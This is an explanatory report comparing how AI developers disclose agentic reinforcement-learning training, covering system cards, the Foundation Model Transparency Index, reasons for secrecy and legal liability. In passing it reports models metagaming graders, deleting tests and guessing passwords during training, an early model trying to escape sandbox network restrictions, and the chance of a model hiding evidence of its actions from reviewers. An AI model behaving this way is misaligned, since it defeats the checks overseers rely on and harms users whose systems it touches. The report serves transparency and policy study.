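OpenAI's vice-president of research, Aidan Clark, told reporters that the company had used more than 100,000 GPUs, the processors used for AI training, according to Fast Company Middle East's *OpenAI unleashes Astra, its most capable and controversial model yet*. The number covers all of Astra's training, and readers would also need to know how long the processors ran to calculate the compute.

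OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) devotes about one of its more than 70 pages to data and training. As in Anthropic's card, the alignment chapter also discusses training, and it includes a section on "metagaming" during training. Metagaming usually means reasoning about how a test or grader works instead of about the task.

System cards make it easier to follow changes between versions. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), from November, has its own training section and a change log, whereas a single EU summary covers both Astra and later releases in the same lifecycle. The summary is more useful on other subjects. For example, OpenAI states there that it trained Astra on more than a million hours each of audio and video.

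### Four accounts side by side

The table compares these three releases with Cursor's Composer 2.

| Release | Was RL used? | Many steps, with tools? | What was rewarded? | How much? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NVIDIA, Nemotron 3 Nano | Yes, with GRPO | Yes, at a mock office and a bank | The correct final database, for agentic tasks | About 1,700 agentic tasks out of 350,000; 2,048 rollouts per update |
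| Cursor, Composer 2 | Yes | Yes, with files, a shell, and code and web search | Correct, concise and well-engineered code | About three-quarters of all compute was Cursor's own, pre-training included |
| Anthropic, Claude Opus 5 | Yes | Yes, judging from the excerpts | Hints only | About 1.5 million episodes reviewed, from thousands of environments |
| OpenAI, GPT-6 Astra | Yes | Strong results on computer use suggest it | Grading changed to improve alignment | More than 100,000 GPUs for all training |

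Voluntary figures are hard to compare because each company chose a different unit, as the last column shows. Even figures in the same unit can mislead. One pass through all of NVIDIA's RL tasks for Nemotron 3 Nano, at 16 attempts each, would produce about 5.6 million rollouts, more than half of the 10 million estimated for Claude Opus 5. Yet Nemotron 3 Nano is a small model, and most of its RL tasks were questions to answer in one response. A rollout might be one multiple-choice answer or several hours of programming, so a count of rollouts means little without their length.

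### The Foundation Model Transparency Index

Researchers at Stanford, Berkeley, Princeton and MIT have tracked voluntary disclosure since 2023. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman et al., 2025) scored 13 companies on 100 yes-or-no indicators. Of these, 34 cover what goes into a model (such as data, labour and compute), 30 cover the model and its release, and 36 cover its use.

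The team asked 23 companies to report on themselves. Seven did, and the team compiled reports on six others from public information. Two people independently scored each company on each indicator. They agreed 89% of the time and discussed their disagreements. Companies could respond to their draft scores, and these responses raised the scores by almost ten points on average.

The average score was 37 in 2023, rose to 58 in 2024 and fell to 41 in 2025. IBM scored 95, the highest in the index's history, while Anthropic scored 46, Google 41 and OpenAI 35. xAI and the image company Midjourney shared last place with 14. Google's disclosures about Gemini 2.5 scored zero on the four indicators for basic model properties, such as size and architecture.

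Changes to the index partly explain the fall. Wan and colleagues made the criteria stricter and kept only nine indicators the same as the year before. Half as many companies submitted reports, and the team scored several developers for the first time. But some of the decline is real. AI21 Labs published its training compute in 2024 but not in 2025. Only about half of the companies disclosed the stages of training and the objective of each, fewer than in earlier editions, even though the indicators on training methods had hardly changed.

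Those indicators, and one on the capabilities a company specifically optimised during post-training, are the closest the index comes to covering agentic training. Seven of the 13 companies disclosed the capabilities they optimised. None of the indicators is specifically about environments, tools or scoring rules, so a developer could earn a high score without describing any of them. The index also leaves out the fullest recipe, NVIDIA's, because the company declined to take part. Microsoft also declined.

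IBM showed that a company can split its figures by stage. It estimated that its Granite 3 8B model cost $10 million: $4 million for data processing, $2 million for preliminary experiments, $2 million for the final pre-training run, and $2 million for post-training and its experiments. The post-training figure isn't all for reinforcement learning (RL), but a separate figure for RL in environments would greatly help to show how much agentic training a model had.

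### Why some developers publish more

Companies that release their models' weights tend to be more transparent. In the index, the five that released the weights of their flagship models outscored the eight that did not in all three areas, mostly because they disclosed more about data and compute. One likely reason is that other developers can adapt an open model more easily if they know how it was trained. Keeping the training method secret also protects a company less once anyone can download the model.

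Developers that release a model's weights don't always explain how they trained it. IBM and AI21 Labs averaged 81, while Alibaba, DeepSeek and Meta, three of the most influential open developers, averaged 30. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) examined sixteen notable open releases and found that none came with the account of training data that the standard definition of open-source AI calls for.

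China's open developers disclose agentic training just as unevenly. MiniMax advertised its simulated software developer, while DeepSeek described only question-and-answer pairs. Cursor published its tools and reward, though it did not release Composer 2's weights.

How much a company discloses may depend more on who its customers are than on its release policy. Wan and colleagues found that the four companies selling mainly to businesses scored more than twice as high as the seven that also serve consumers. They suggest that businesses want evidence of how a developer built its model because they take on some of the model's risks when they build products on it. People using a chatbot at home have little use for that evidence.

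NVIDIA says it released its RL software to help others train at scale and build environments together. It also has a commercial reason to be open, because it sells the processors on which most of them would train. It therefore benefits if a published recipe leads more companies to take up agentic training.

### Why others withhold

Competition is the most obvious reason to withhold details. Mozilla estimates that open models trail the best closed ones by about four months, so closed developers have a short lead to protect. Published methods can spread quickly. DeepSeek's researchers described GRPO in 2024, and NVIDIA was using it by 2025. Wan and colleagues suggest that companies also treat compute as a competitive advantage. But a developer could answer the four questions without releasing its tasks or code, and a rival would gain much less from the sentence "we rewarded passing hidden tests"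 than from the tests themselves.

Developers also cite the risk of misuse as a reason to withhold details. When Anthropic asked another of its models to review the draft alignment section, it told the model that the company did not want to reveal competitively sensitive information or draw undue attention to ways of misusing the model being described. Some details of agentic training do carry this risk. Anthropic reports that an early version of Claude Opus 5 tried to escape a sandbox's network restrictions with a method similar to one that an earlier model had exploited in training, but it doesn't explain how the method works.

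Eight companies in the index, including Anthropic and Google, described how they protect their model weights from theft. Anthropic and Google cite security as a reason for not disclosing other things. Wan and colleagues conclude that describing weight protections at that level of detail does little or no harm to security.

Lawsuits give developers another reason not to disclose. Anthropic paid $1.5 billion to settle a copyright case, and Wan and colleagues argue that such cases discourage companies from describing their data. Copyright risk matters less for rollouts, which the model writes itself, although the tasks may come from other people's code. For agentic training, the larger risk is probably that a disclosure could be used against the company. If a company reports that its model deleted tests during training and the model later damages a customer's system, the customer can argue that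 the company should have foreseen the damage. A competitor that publishes nothing keeps such evidence private unless a court orders its release.

IBM satisfied all 34 indicators on how it built its model, while Midjourney and Mistral satisfied none, so a company's own choices clearly affect how much it discloses. OpenAI or Anthropic might still lose more than IBM by publishing as much, because IBM's model cost $10 million to build, which is far from the frontier, and IBM had fewer secrets of value to competitors.

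### What an unchecked statement is worth

Outsiders can check some of NVIDIA's claims because the company released software and data. A researcher could run the mock office, send an email to the wrong person, and see whether the scoring program withholds the reward. But the researcher could not confirm how often NVIDIA used that environment in the actual training run without repeating the run and comparing the results.

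Readers have to take Anthropic's account largely on trust because outsiders can't check the number of episodes and environments. Even Anthropic had only a partial view of its own rollouts. If Claude had hidden evidence of its actions in one of every 10,000 episodes, the 1.5 million episodes would include about 150 such cases, but a random sample of 400 full transcripts would have only about a 4% chance of including any. Anthropic would have had to rely on Claude Opus 4.8 to notice the others and include them in its summaries.

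Anthropic gave Claude Mythos 5, a stronger model, access to many of its internal discussions and asked whether the draft misrepresented them. Mythos 5 judged the section honest but reported two main shortfalls. The draft did not discuss how Claude Opus 5 behaves when it directs other agents, and it understated how often Opus 5 made confident claims and then withdrew them. Anthropic revised the section and published the review. This check is better than none, but Anthropic chose the reviewer, its instructions and what it could read.

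The content of Anthropic's card is a better reason to believe it. Companies have an incentive to exaggerate what their models can do, but little incentive to make up reports of a model guessing passwords or deleting tests, so these embarrassing details are fairly credible. The card could still be incomplete, since a company can disclose a minor fault and omit a serious one.

Developers can also stop making these voluntary disclosures. No law would require NVIDIA to publish a similar table for its next model, or Anthropic to count episodes again. Between the 2024 and 2025 editions of the index, Mistral's score fell by 37 points, Meta's by 29 and OpenAI's by 14. Stricter indicators explain part of each fall, but Wan and colleagues found no market pressure likely to reverse the trend on many of the subjects where companies are most secretive.

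### When a false statement is illegal

SB 53's ban on materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk also covers these documents, so California can seek a penalty from a large developer that makes such a statement in a system card. New York will be able to do the same once the RAISE Act takes effect.

Some statements about training fall within the ban. Anthropic writes that Claude Opus 5 was "not specifically trained for cyber tasks", and that any skill at hacking probably comes from its general ability. Cyberattacks without meaningful human oversight are among the catastrophic risks in the law. If Anthropic had trained the model in hundreds of hacking environments, California could argue that the company had misled the public about such a risk. A wrong count of training episodes would be much harder to penalise, because the state would have to show that the number mattered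 to a reader's view of the danger.

California's ban wouldn't cover a false statement about Nemotron 3 Nano, because pre-training took about 5 × 10^23 operations, less than 1% of the state's threshold. That estimate uses the European Commission's formula and counts only the roughly 3.6 billion parameters active at a time. A deceived customer may still have a claim under consumer-protection law, and investors in a listed company such as NVIDIA may have one under securities law. Either would have to show that the statement mattered to a decision, which is unlikely for a table of RL tasks.

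In the EU, providers can be fined for giving regulators incorrect information, but these fines don't cover a technical report or system card as such. Publishing one still limits what a provider can plausibly tell regulators. After reading Anthropic's card, for example, an official could ask for a list of the thousands of environments and the scoring rule in each. Anthropic could not credibly reply that it had none, and a false answer could bring a fine.
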